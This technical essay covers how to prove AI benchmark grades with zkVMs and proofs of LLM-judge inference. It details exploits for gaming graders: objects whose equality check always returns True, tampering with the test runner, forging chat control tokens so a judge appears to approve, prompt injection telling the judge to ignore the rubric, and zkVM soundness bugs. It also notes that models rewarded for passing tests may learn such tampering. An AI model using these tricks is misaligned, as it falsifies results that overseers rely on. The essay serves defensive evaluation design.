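LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* shows how code inside a guest program can change a proved result. LambdaClass wrote a guest with a correct test for prime numbers, then added one line that let the prover write a byte to any memory address. In SP1, writing to address 0 changed the processor's register 0, which RISC-V requires to always hold zero. The test then reported that 42 is prime, and the verifier accepted the proof.

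Succinct answered that it did not regard this as a security concern because it assumes that SP1's users prove programs that are "well-formed and not malicious". That assumption is reasonable for a company that proves its own software. In a coding evaluation, however, the guest runs code that a language model wrote, and the model's developer benefits if that code changes its own grade. The developer could train the model to write such code. Some models may also learn to write it without the developer intending it, if their training rewarded them for passing tests.

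Python code cannot normally write to arbitrary addresses, but it can interfere with a test that runs in the same interpreter. If the runner checks whether `f(3) == 9`, a submission can return an object that defines `==` to always return `True`. It can also replace the functions that the runner uses to report failures, or search the interpreter's memory for the expected results.

To prevent this, the runner should start a fresh interpreter for every test and give it only the submission and the input. When the submission finishes, the interpreter writes the result as plain bytes, and code outside the interpreter compares them with the expected bytes. On an ordinary computer, the operating system would isolate each test in its own process. A guest has no processes, so the isolation depends on the interpreter having no flaw that lets Python code escape.

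Separate proofs give stronger isolation. The first guest runs the submission and publishes commitments to the code, the input and the returned bytes. A second guest, which contains no model-written code, opens the commitment to the returned bytes and compares them with the expected results. The submission can't read the expected results because they are never in the first guest's memory. A submission that escaped from its interpreter could still make the first guest misreport its input, so the choice of interpreter still matters.

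The third row of the cost table has the highest figure because of the fresh interpreters. A developer could lower that figure by building the memory of an already started interpreter into the guest, so that each test would load only the pages it uses. At RISC Zero's average of 1,130 cycles per page, loading 10 MB would take about 11 million cycles instead of the assumed 50 million.

### Tests that pass faulty code

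Even an isolated submission that passes every test may be wrong, because ten inputs cannot cover everything a function should do. A model asked to sort a list might write code that drops duplicates, and that code would pass if no test list contained any.

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of weak tests on HumanEval scores by adding about 80 times as many tests. The models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3% with one attempt per problem, and by up to 28.9% with 100 attempts. Weak tests distort scores more when a model gets more attempts, because it has more chances to produce wrong code that happens to pass.

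Larger projects have the same problem. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined fixes by three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark counted 7.8% of the fixes as correct even though they failed other tests that the project's developers had written. Of the fixes that passed, 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix on at least some inputs, and the researchers inspected these and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. Altogether, the weak tests raised the tools' success rates by 6.2 percentage points. If the same happened in the running example, a proved score of 600 would correspond to about 538 correct programs.

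Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found when it audited tasks that its o3 model often failed. The true number of correct programs may therefore be above or below the score.

If the submissions are secret, readers cannot run better tests on them later. But the developer still has the committed outputs, so it can prove a new total on stronger tests without running the model again. The parties should agree to this beforehand, because a developer who expects a lower score has little reason to do it voluntarily.

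### Faults in the zkVMs themselves

All of these grades depend on the zkVM's equations describing the processor correctly. Researchers have repeatedly found that they do not. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them: RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. Eight were *completeness* bugs, which can prevent an honest prover from proving a valid run. The other three were *soundness* bugs, which let a dishonest prover prove a false result.

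Their tool writes several versions of the same calculation, such as $b+c$ and $(c+0)+b$, and combines them into one program that reports success only if all the results agree. If the program crashes or reports a disagreement, the zkVM has a bug. The tool then imitates a dishonest prover by altering an instruction during the run and checks whether the normal verifier accepts the resulting proof.

In RISC Zero, the altered prover replaced the divisor in "7 modulo 5" with 7 and produced a valid proof that the remainder is 0. This worked because the equations did not distinguish the values of an instruction's two input registers. The bug affected every instruction with three register operands in versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, and earlier audits had missed it. RISC Zero paid the researchers $50,000 and moved all its clients to a corrected release. In a grading program, a dishonest prover could use a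 fault of this kind to get a perfect score. If the runner compared a result with the expected one by subtraction, the prover could subtract the result from itself, get 0, and pass every test.

Such faults often come from a single missing check. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenVM. Some instructions contain a 12-bit number, which the circuit split into two pieces. The number −1 is encoded as $4{,}095=255+15\times256$, so its pieces are 255 and 15. The circuit did not check that the second piece was below 16, so a prover could replace the 15 with 31 and calculate with 8,191.

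Wen and colleagues' tool found 14 new bugs in the latest versions of six zkVMs, and the developers have fixed them all. In a test on 37 known bugs, it found 25, while Arguzz found five. But it missed seven of the nine in SP1, so a zkVM in which it finds no bugs may still have serious faults. Takahashi and colleagues found another 11 vulnerabilities in five zkVMs. Developers had confirmed six and fixed three when the paper appeared. Unlike random testing, their method can also certify that the equations allow only one trace for a given program, though only within a limited range of inputs.

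Comparing zkVMs with one another has turned up bugs that are less dangerous. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a tool that runs the same program on several zkVMs and on a trusted simulator, and reports any difference. It found seven bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM, none of which produced an accepted proof of a false result. Three were completeness bugs, and in the other four the executor broke the RISC-V rules. In one of those four, OpenVM reported that it had completed a proof, which then failed verification.

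Completeness bugs are mostly a nuisance in an evaluation, where they may leave the developer unable to prove some grades. A shared interpreter lowers this risk because the processor runs the same interpreter machine code for every submission, and the developer can test that code on many other programs before the evaluation.

The compiler can also introduce errors. While testing RISC Zero, Hochrainer and colleagues found that version 1.80 of the Rust compiler evaluated one logical expression incorrectly. A zkVM would still produce a valid proof of the wrong answer, because it proves the execution of the compiled machine code, not of the source code.

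### Versions and second provers

A published score should include the zkVM version and the guest's verification key. If researchers later find a soundness bug in that version, readers will know which scores it affects. The developer can prove the same total again with a corrected release, since the outputs and tests haven't changed. The parties should agree in advance that the developer must do this, and on a date after which readers reject proofs from the faulty version. A developer who refuses to repeat the proof would then lose the score. Recording the version does not reveal whether anyone exploited the bug, since a forged proof looks just like an honest one.

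The parties can also require proofs from two different zkVMs. To forge a grade, a developer would then need to exploit a soundness bug in each, and both bugs would have to allow the same false total. A second proof adds a few dollars at the costs estimated above, plus the work of adapting the guest program to the second zkVM.

However, two zkVMs can have similar bugs. Wen and colleagues found the same class of error independently in three of the six they tested. In each, a program or prover could change register 0, as in LambdaClass's attack. *SoK* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a zkVM into three layers: the instruction set, the virtual machine and the proving system. A second prover helps most if it differs from the first in all three, but most zkVMs use RISC-V, so their designers face the same awkward cases. If both guests use the same compiler, interpreter and tests, a fault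 in any of these will produce the same wrong grade twice.

Formal verification could provide stronger evidence by proving mathematically that the equations match the instruction set. According to zkSecurity, Succinct and Nethermind have done this for the core instructions of a newer version of SP1, and the Ethereum Foundation is funding similar work to achieve bug-free zkVMs by 2027. The SP1 work covered only soundness, and a completeness bug in a jump instruction went unnoticed. Soundness matters more for a grading proof, because people would notice a missing grade but not a forged one.

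## Proving the verdict of a language-model judge

If the 1,000 questions ask for explanations instead of programs, a language-model judge grades the answers. It reads each question, the answer and a rubric (written grading instructions), then outputs a verdict such as "pass" or "fail".

The grader $G$ then has three parts:

$$t_i=P(x_i,a_i,y_i),\qquad v_i=J(W_J,t_i),\qquad g_i=E(v_i).$$

$P$ builds the judge's prompt $t_i$ from the question, the reference answer and the output. $J$ runs the judge with weights $W_J$, and $E$ turns its reply $v_i$ into a grade of 0 or 1. In practice, the proof has to cover five steps:

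1. Open the commitment to the output.
2. Convert the output to the judge's tokens.
3. Insert those tokens into the committed prompt, next to the question, rubric and reference answer.
4. Run the judge.
5. Extract the verdict from its reply.

A proof of inference covers step 4. On its own, it shows only that the judge passed some text, which might not be the text that the candidate model wrote.

### Building the judge's prompt

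The candidate model and the judge usually have different tokenizers, so the candidate's tokens must be converted to bytes, as in text matching, and then to the judge's tokens. The second conversion can let the prover choose among token sequences that spell the same text. If the judge's vocabulary contains "unfair", "un" and "fair", two sequences spell "unfair", and a 1,000-token explanation has an enormous number of possible spellings. The judge's verdict may depend on which sequence it receives, so a prover could keep trying sequences until the judge passed a wrong answer. The proof must therefore show that the tokens are the ones the agreed tokenizer produces, not just that they spell the committed output.

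In Sable, the verifier handles this step. Solberg has the verifier itself tokenize the text and reject any proof about a sequence whose beginning is hidden. A reader who isn't allowed to see the outputs can't do this. The developer can instead run the tokenizer in a zkVM and publish a commitment to the tokens, which the inference proof then opens.

Control tokens need more care. They mark the structure of a conversation, such as where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Suppose an output contains the characters that spell the end-of-message marker, followed by the marker that opens the judge's reply and the words "The answer is correct." If the tokenizer converts those characters into real control tokens, the judge receives a conversation in which its reply already approves the answer. It will probably then write "pass", and the proof will still be valid.

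FlashProve-Next, a proof system for commercial model services, prevents this with *typed segments*. It divides a request into segments of control markers, text, placeholders for images and other media, tool results, and hidden history from earlier turns. The system tokenizes each segment separately, and only control segments can produce control tokens. If the characters of a control marker appear in a text segment, the system treats them as ordinary letters and punctuation. In a grading proof, the candidate's output would be a text segment.

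Song also forbids tokens that span two segments. Otherwise, a line break at the end of the instructions could merge with one at the start of an output, which would change the instructions' tokens. The rule keeps the tokens in the fixed parts of the prompt the same for every output, so a circuit can treat them as constants.

If the judge and the candidate model share a tokenizer, the developer can skip the conversion and pass the candidate's tokens directly to the judge. This brings back the problem with control tokens, because the candidate can generate them and a developer could train it to do so. The circuit must then check every output token against the list of control tokens. If control tokens have the highest numbers in the vocabulary, this takes one range check per token.

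An output can still contain a plain-language instruction to ignore the rubric. Typed segments don't prevent that, and whether the judge follows the instruction depends on how reliable the judge is.

The length of the output determines where the closing instructions begin, and it can also reveal something about a secret output. Song's definition of privacy allows the verifier to learn token counts. Parties can hide them by padding every prompt to the maximum length and having the circuit ignore the padding, but the developer then has to prove the longest case every time. Equal lengths also make it easier to prove several verdicts together, since Sable's batches require prompts of equal length and replies of equal length.

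### Who can prove the verdicts

| Judge's weights | Outputs | Who can prove the verdicts | What the proof must hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Anyone, and readers can rerun the judge | Nothing |
| Public | Secret | The developer | The judge's input and its verdicts |
| Secret | Public | The judge's owner | The judge's weights |
| Secret | Secret | The judge's owner, after reading the outputs | The weights, input and verdicts |

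A developer with secret outputs will usually want a judge with public weights, so that outsiders can test it. Most proof systems for language models were designed for a customer who knows the prompt and a provider who hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents its system, FlashProve, as a way for users to check that a response came from the model a provider had committed to. The customer already has the prompt and the reply, so neither needs hiding. For grading, both must be part of the witness, the proof's private input, and the public input must contain commitments to them instead.

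*NanoZK* already allows this for the prompt. The prover supplies the prompt as part of the witness, and the auditor sees only a hash derived from it. The paper's privacy argument assumes that the prompt is hard to guess. That is reasonable if the prompt contains a 1,000-token output, such as an explanation. If the output is one word and the rest of the prompt is public, the prover needs to add a random string before hashing, or the auditor could find the word by testing guesses against the hash.

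Sable's lack of zero knowledge matters even when the judge's weights are public, because its proofs also expose values computed from the prompt, which contains the output being graded. Solberg warns that batching requests from different clients would leak their prompts to one another. A developer could use Sable for secret outputs only if the verifier were an auditor allowed to read them.

Some evaluators use a closed judge, which another company runs behind an API. The developer can't prove the judge's verdicts, because the judge's weights are part of the witness and only the owner has them. If the owner proved the verdicts, it would see every output being graded, since the prover always sees the prompt. Song designed FlashProve-Next for such services, but version 1 does not cover user-chosen sampling settings or the token probabilities that some APIs return, so an evaluator who wants to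 fix the judge's temperature or grade by its probabilities would need a later version. Without a proof from the owner, a stored API reply shows only what the developer says it received.

### How sumcheck and lookups prove a transformer

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which alternate matrix multiplications with a few nonlinear functions. A 32-billion-parameter model performs roughly 32 billion multiplications per token, far too many to check one at a time. Many proof systems check the matrix multiplications with the *sumcheck protocol* and the nonlinear functions with lookups.

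Suppose one step of the judge multiplies the values (2, 3) by the weights (4, 5) and adds the products, and the prover claims that the result is 23. Each pair of numbers can be written as a straight line. The line $a(x)=2+x$ gives 2 at $x=0$ and 3 at $x=1$, and $b(x)=4+x$ gives 4 and 5. Their product is

$$g(x)=a(x)\,b(x)=x^2+6x+8,$$

and the prover's claim is that $g(0)+g(1)=23$.

The prover sends $g$. The verifier checks that $8+15=23$ and then picks a random value of $x$, say 10. Since $g(10)=168$, the prover now has to show that $a(10)\,b(10)=168$, which it does by proving that $a(10)=12$ and $b(10)=14$. A prover that claimed 24 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at most at two points. In Sable, the random value comes from a field of about $2^{124}$ elements, so the chance of picking one of those points is negligible.

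Each round halves the list, so a list of 4,096 numbers takes only 12 rounds, and the verifier does far less work than the original calculation required. The final claim about $b$ is about the weights at one point, and the prover settles it by opening the weight commitment there. The final claim about $a$ is about the previous layer's output, so it becomes a claim about that layer. The proof continues backwards this way from the verdict to the tokens of the prompt.

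Lookups handle the operations that are not sums of products. In an integer version, many of these are roundings. To divide 1,005 by 16 and round, the prover supplies the answer 63, and the circuit checks that

$$0\le 1{,}005+8-16\times 63<16.$$

The middle expression is 5, so the check succeeds. It would be 21 for 62 and −11 for 64, so 63 is the only answer that passes. The values of functions such as exponentials come from precomputed tables.

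Systems such as Sable check many lookups together using a sum of fractions. If the looked-up values are $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and the table contains each value $w$, the prover states how many times, $m_w$, each $w$ was used and shows that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{Z-u_i}=\sum_{w}\frac{m_w}{Z-w}$$

at a random $Z$. For the values 3, 3 and 5, both sides equal $2/(Z-3)+1/(Z-5)$. A value of 7 that is not in the table would add $1/(Z-7)$ to the left side, and nothing on the right could match it.

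This check fails if there are too many lookups. In arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, adding $p$ copies of $1/(Z-7)$ gives 0, so a prover could hide $p$ copies of a false value. Sable makes about 108 billion lookups, roughly 50 times its prime, to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg therefore splits them into 103 groups, each smaller than the prime.

### Systems and speeds

In 2025, proofs of language models still covered quite small models or only parts of the process. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in under 25 seconds. An earlier system, zkLLM, had handled a model with 13 billion parameters, taking 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on an A100 graphics card.

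In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) argue that neither zkGPT nor zkLLM proves a complete reply, because zkGPT covers a single token and zkLLM concentrates on components such as softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities). DeepProve covers every generated token. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, and a verifier needs 1 to 3.7 seconds to check a proof. With the work spread over several machines, it reached 1,855 tokens a minute.

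DeepProve is faster partly because it certifies the finished text instead of encoding the whole generation process. A model normally runs once for each new token, but a single pass over the finished text gives the model's prediction at every position. The proof then only has to confirm that each generated token follows from the text before it. Solberg uses the same kind of single pass in Sable.

Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 card, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Four such sequences in one proof take 253 seconds, or 4.4 cents each. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total length, takes 398 seconds because the model's attention step compares each token with all the earlier ones. A developer should therefore give each output its own judge prompt and prove several prompts together, instead of putting several outputs into one long prompt.

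FlashProve's 400-billion-parameter model is Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 16 billion parameters for each token. According to Solberg's comparison, FlashProve reaches its speed of about 111 tokens a second on one H100 card, in batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens. Its proofs are zero-knowledge and are about 18.8 MB per request, compared with 135 MiB for a 4,096-token Sable proof. Anthropic's team also proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, but only tested the software that implements it. The commitment to the weights can be used for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million windows, which is plenty for grading.

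| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Zero-knowledge | Generated tokens checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMa-2-13B | 2.6 | Yes | Not a complete reply |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | Yes | All |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 111 | Yes | One by default |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | No | All, including the stopping rule |

The hardware and the models differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Solberg also divided each system's proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters used per token. By this measure, zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds, FlashProve 0.56, and Sable 0.48 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-32B.

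Published overheads need similar care because they use different baselines. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model on Solberg's own software. Pogorelec reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve, but Song notes that this figure comes from a comparison with a fast 8-bit floating-point service. Against a service of that kind, Sable's overhead is about 90 times, which is within the range reported for FlashProve.

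For the running example, FlashProve's short window is a bigger limitation than its speed. A 1,000-token output leaves 24 tokens for the question, the rubric, the reference answer and the verdict. The developer would need a system with a longer window or a test with shorter answers. The startup Attestable has announced a prover with a 16,000-token window, though noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls its benchmarks alpha results.

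A judge may also have a different architecture from the candidate model. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable operators so that one set of components can serve many models. Adapting a proof system to a new architecture can take substantial work. To move Sable from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Solberg had to add a further normalisation step for both Qwen3 models and, for one of them, a way to prove which experts (alternative sub-networks) each token used.

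### One-token verdicts and written reasoning

A judge can reply with a single token, "pass" or "fail", or write out its reasoning first. A single token is the simplest case for a proof. The circuit can compare the scores that the judge gives to the two tokens:

$$g_i=1 \quad\text{if}\quad z_{\text{pass}}>z_{\text{fail}},\qquad g_i=0 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

Limiting the judge to the two verdict tokens means that the circuit needs only one comparison and always produces a grade. If the judge could choose any token, the circuit would have to compare the chosen token's score with those of the whole vocabulary, which has 152,064 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B. The judge might also begin with a word such as "The", which is neither verdict.

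When the judge writes out its reasoning, the circuit has to find the verdict in the text, using the pattern matching already described. Some systems can restrict the judge's output format instead. For example, FlashProve-Next can prove that a model followed a fixed JSON schema, which could require a field containing either "pass" or "fail".

Sable's proving time depends on the total length of the sequence and hardly at all on how much of it the model generated, so a judge's reasoning takes about as long to prove as the same number of prompt tokens. Suppose the judge's prompt contains the 1,000-token output and 500 tokens of other material. If the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning, the sequence grows from about 1,500 tokens to 1,800, and the proof takes roughly 20% longer, or about 7 seconds at Sable's speed of 22.6 milliseconds per token. Generating the 300 tokens one at a time takes about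 11 seconds on Solberg's software, though a server that handles many requests at once needs much less time per request.

If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, the proof has to check many more tokens. FlashProve's default proof checks only one, the most likely token after a given window of text. That is enough for a one-token verdict, but any reasoning before the verdict is part of the window, and the proof does not show whether the judge wrote it. A developer could write "The derivation is correct at every step, so the verdict is" and obtain a valid proof that the judge's next token is "pass".

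FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but Solberg describes its criterion as looser than requiring each to be the judge's most likely token. If two tokens were acceptable at 20 positions in a 300-token reply, the prover could choose among about a million versions of the reasoning, and some of them might lead to a different verdict. Sable's circuit accepts only one token at each position, so the prover has no such choice.

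The proof must also show where the judge's reply ended, as it must for the candidate's outputs. Sable's proof does this, but FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as complete, so a developer could cut a reply after "Pass on style" and hide the fail that followed.

The parties also have to fix the judge's random seed, as they do for the candidate model. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is simpler, because the judge then always picks its most likely token and the seed has no effect.

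Whether reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate depends on the judge and the task. It should help most when a judge has to follow a long derivation, because a one-token verdict leaves no room to write down intermediate steps. A judge may need no reasoning to compare a short factual answer with a reference answer. If their proof system checks every token, the parties should test the judge with and without reasoning on the same labelled outputs and choose the more accurate form, since the extra proving time is modest.

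### The integer version is a different judge

Most systems that prove a whole inference prove an integer version of the judge, and its verdicts can differ from the original's. Solberg compared each model's most likely next token at almost 300,000 positions in Wikipedia text. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version agreed with the original at 86.3% of positions, while an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version agreed at 95.5%. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models agreed with their originals at 82.4% and 88.7% of positions. For FlashProve's model, the disagreement rate was 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

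Verdicts probably agree more often than this, because a judge choosing between "pass" and "fail" often strongly prefers one, while at many points in an article several next words would be good. On MMLU, where the model also chooses among a few fixed options, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%.

But two versions of a model can get similar scores and still differ on many answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 1.7 points below the original. Of the 1,319 problems, 54 were solved only by the original and 31 only by the integer version, so their results differed on 85 problems, or 6.4%. If a judge's verdicts changed at the same rate, about 64 of the 1,000 grades would flip, even if the total changed by only 17.

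The flips should mostly affect borderline cases. Solberg measured the gap between the scores of each model's best and second-best MMLU answers in *nats*, where a gap of 2 nats makes the best answer about seven times as likely as the second. The median gap was 5.6 to 8.3 nats, depending on the model, and the integer versions shifted it by about 2 nats. A shift of that size would usually be too small to change a confident verdict.

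These differences have more chances to matter when the judge writes out its reasoning. At 86.3% agreement per token, and assuming each position is independent, the two versions would write the same first ten tokens about 23% of the time. Their style can also differ. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 answers with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the original. If a judge's style changed this much, a pattern designed to extract the verdict from the original's replies might no longer work.

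The parties can avoid the mismatch by treating the integer version as the judge from the start. This works because nobody needs the original judge, whereas readers usually care about the original candidate model because customers use it. The parties then have to measure the integer judge's accuracy on labelled outputs, since figures published for the original judge don't apply to it.

They also have to fix every constant in the integer version. Besides the weights, an integer model has scales, shifts and tables that its designer chooses. Solberg changed how two Qwen3 models divided numerical precision between two parts of the attention step, and their MMLU scores rose by 2.6 and 3.0 points with no increase in proving time. A developer with the same freedom could try many settings and keep the most lenient judge. Sable therefore has a separate public digest for these constants, which Solberg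 says must never come from the prover. For a public judge, readers can recompute the digest from the original weights and the published conversion program.

Using more precise integers brings the two versions closer but makes the proof take longer. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for part of the attention step would recover 37% of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-32B's integer version lost in predicting Wikipedia text. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof would then take 1.3 times as long.

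An integer version can also fail to produce a verdict. If a value inside the model leaves its permitted range, Sable's calculation is undefined and an honest prover has to stop. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. Someone who knows the judge's weights could still search for text that causes this failure, and a developer could train its model to write that text. The agreed rule for missing items should therefore count an undefined verdict against the developer.

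### Proofs that tolerate some errors

FlashProve-Next avoids integer versions by checking the ordinary floating-point run. The provider commits to the values computed during the run, and the proof checks a random sample of the calculations, allowing for small rounding differences. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also replaces a full proof with sampled checks to reduce the prover's work. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random checks find an error with probability

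$$1-(1-\sigma)^k.$$

This works well when a large part of the computation is wrong, as when a provider secretly runs a cheaper model, but it is much weaker against a single false step. Song states the guarantee in terms of two thresholds, one for the share of bad computation and one for the share of generated tokens that break the sampling rule. Both are 0.5 by default, so a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every response and still pass.

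A judge's verdict can be a single token. If the judge writes 300 tokens of reasoning and then "fail", changing the last token to "pass" reverses the grade but alters only one token in 301, or 0.3%, which is far below the threshold. A developer could do this for every failed answer and report a perfect score. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the system's guarantees because it targets providers who cheat to reduce computation. A developer can gain a point by falsifying a verdict without reducing computation.

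Lowering the threshold quickly becomes expensive:

| Tolerated share of errors | Samples needed | Relative proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song divides the samples equally among three groups of checks. By the same formula, catching one bad token in 301 would take more than 21,000 samples in the group that checks tokens, so it would be simpler to check all 301.

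If the judge generates only one token, the token check will catch a false one because it is the whole reply. But the developer can instead falsify the computation behind the token. The verdict depends directly on the last layer's values at the last position, which account for a tiny share of the total work. Changing those values could turn a fail into a pass while leaving nearly all the sampled calculations correct.

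Song describes an even larger gap called *prefix collapse*, in which a cheating provider zeroes the model's internal values for the earlier tokens from some layer onwards. In one estimate for an 80-layer model, this removes 92% of the computation on those tokens, but the proof system counts only about 4% of the work as bad. Song considers the attack exotic because its only use is to get past the checks. In a judge's prompt, though, the earlier tokens include the answer being graded, so the judge would lose access to that answer in most of its layers.

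The proof of a verdict should therefore cover the judge's whole computation, as Sable's does. To save work, a developer can sample whole verdicts instead of parts of each one. The developer commits to all 1,000 verdicts, a public random value then selects 100, and the developer proves those in full. If the developer falsified 30 verdicts, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. A single falsified verdict would be in the sample only 10% of the time, but it would change the score by only one point.

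## Measuring how far a proved judge can be trusted

Suppose the judge passes 300 of the 1,000 explanations, and the developer proves every verdict. As with a rule-based grader, the proof shows that the committed judge returned "pass" 300 times, but not that 300 explanations are correct.

The reader no longer has to trust the developer to run the judge honestly, but still depends on the judge's training and the rubric. The training determines which answers the judge accepts, and the rubric defines a correct answer. The reader must also trust whoever chose the judge and rubric. A developer could privately test twenty judges on practice outputs and propose the most lenient one. Commitments don't prevent this, because the developer already has the candidate model when the parties agree on a judge. The test's owner or an auditor should therefore choose the judge and rubric.

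Gong, Liu and Li demonstrated in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) that a proof about secret weights does not certify the model's declared size or quality. Public weights avoid this limit and let outsiders test the judge.

### How often judges agree with people

The research organisation RAND tested whether elaborate prompts make language models better graders. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

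- **Single rubric:** one prompt contains the task, the scoring scale and the answer.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each required point in a separate call, and the grader adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software searches for the prompt that works best on synthetic graded answers.

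The experiments used five models and four sets of expert-graded material: 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses to harmful requests. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale.

| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
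| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 43.6 |
| List of items | – | 14.4 | 8.6 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | – | – | 23.5 |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 46.9 |
| Non-expert people | 15.9 | 18.7 | – | – |

The single rubric had the lowest error on three of the four sets and nearly the lowest on the fourth. It is also the easiest method to prove, because each answer needs only one run of the judge. Some biology answers had 22 required points, so grading one of them with the list-of-items method would take 22 proofs. Dev and colleagues suspect that prompt optimisation did badly because it overfitted to the synthetic answers.

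GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost, but only three people graded each set. On the biology answers, its advantage was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between graders. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so current judges probably make fewer errors. All five are closed, so only their owners could prove their verdicts. The open-weight judges in the study, from the older Prometheus family, had errors of 28.6% on the essays and 34.6% on the harmful requests.

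Judges trained specifically for grading can be both smaller and more accurate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such judges in *CompassVerifier*, and a test for them called VerifierBench. They collected over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and removed those on which several weaker models agreed on the verdict, since these were easy to grade. A stronger model then graded the rest with several prompts, and people labelled most of the cases still in dispute.

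On this deliberately difficult set, the 32-billion-parameter CompassVerifier gave the right verdict 90.8% of the time and the 3-billion-parameter version 85.0%. GPT-4.1 reached 81.1%, and Qwen2.5-32B, a general model, 63.8%. Proving time grows with the number of parameters, so a good 3-billion-parameter judge could save a developer a lot of computation. CompassVerifier was weakest in mathematics, where even the largest version reached 84.1%.

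CompassVerifier's training data came from the same collection as the test, which may inflate its results. On the hard part of a separate benchmark, the largest version scored 89.7% with its own prompt and 86.8% with the benchmark's prompt. The parties should therefore measure the judge with the exact prompt they commit to. VerifierBench also measures only how well a judge compares a final answer with a reference. It leaves out proofs and open-ended questions, so its figures don't show how well a judge grades a 1,000-token explanation.

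Judges do much worse when a bad answer looks good. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more polished of two answers is the worse one. The judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. On the benchmark's easy part, the median judge agreed 89% of the time. A judge's published accuracy is therefore little guide to its reliability unless the test resembles the outputs it will grade.

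### Length, position and family

Random errors partly cancel out over 1,000 answers, but biases don't. In LLMBar's adversarial part, always picking the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, so when the judges err there, they usually pick the longer answer.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the judges often contained the right information anyway. They trained a small classifier on each judge's internal values, and it agreed with people 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. A proof of the judge's computation already covers those internal values, so a circuit could include such a classifier with little extra work. However, the classifier gave no advantage when a judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, as in the running example.

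Position bias arises when a judge compares two answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from judges in four open-weight model families, which compared answers in both orders. Swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Grading each answer separately avoids the problem. If an evaluation needs comparisons, the developer should prove the verdict for both orders, which doubles the work. The parties also need a rule for pairs where the verdicts conflict.

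The same study measured bias towards a judge's own model family. A Qwen judge may rate Qwen's answers higher because they are better, so Awuni and colleagues kept the candidate fixed and compared judges. In all four families, the candidate's answers did better with a judge from their own family than with the others, by 6.7 percentage points on average. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, was 1.09 points. Familiar wording seems to explain much of the effect. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's answers, and accounting for this reduced the measured bias by 61%.

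Precise rubrics don't remove a judge's bias toward its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs passed particular unit tests, a question with an objective answer. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding the name of each output's author removed only about 8% of the bias.

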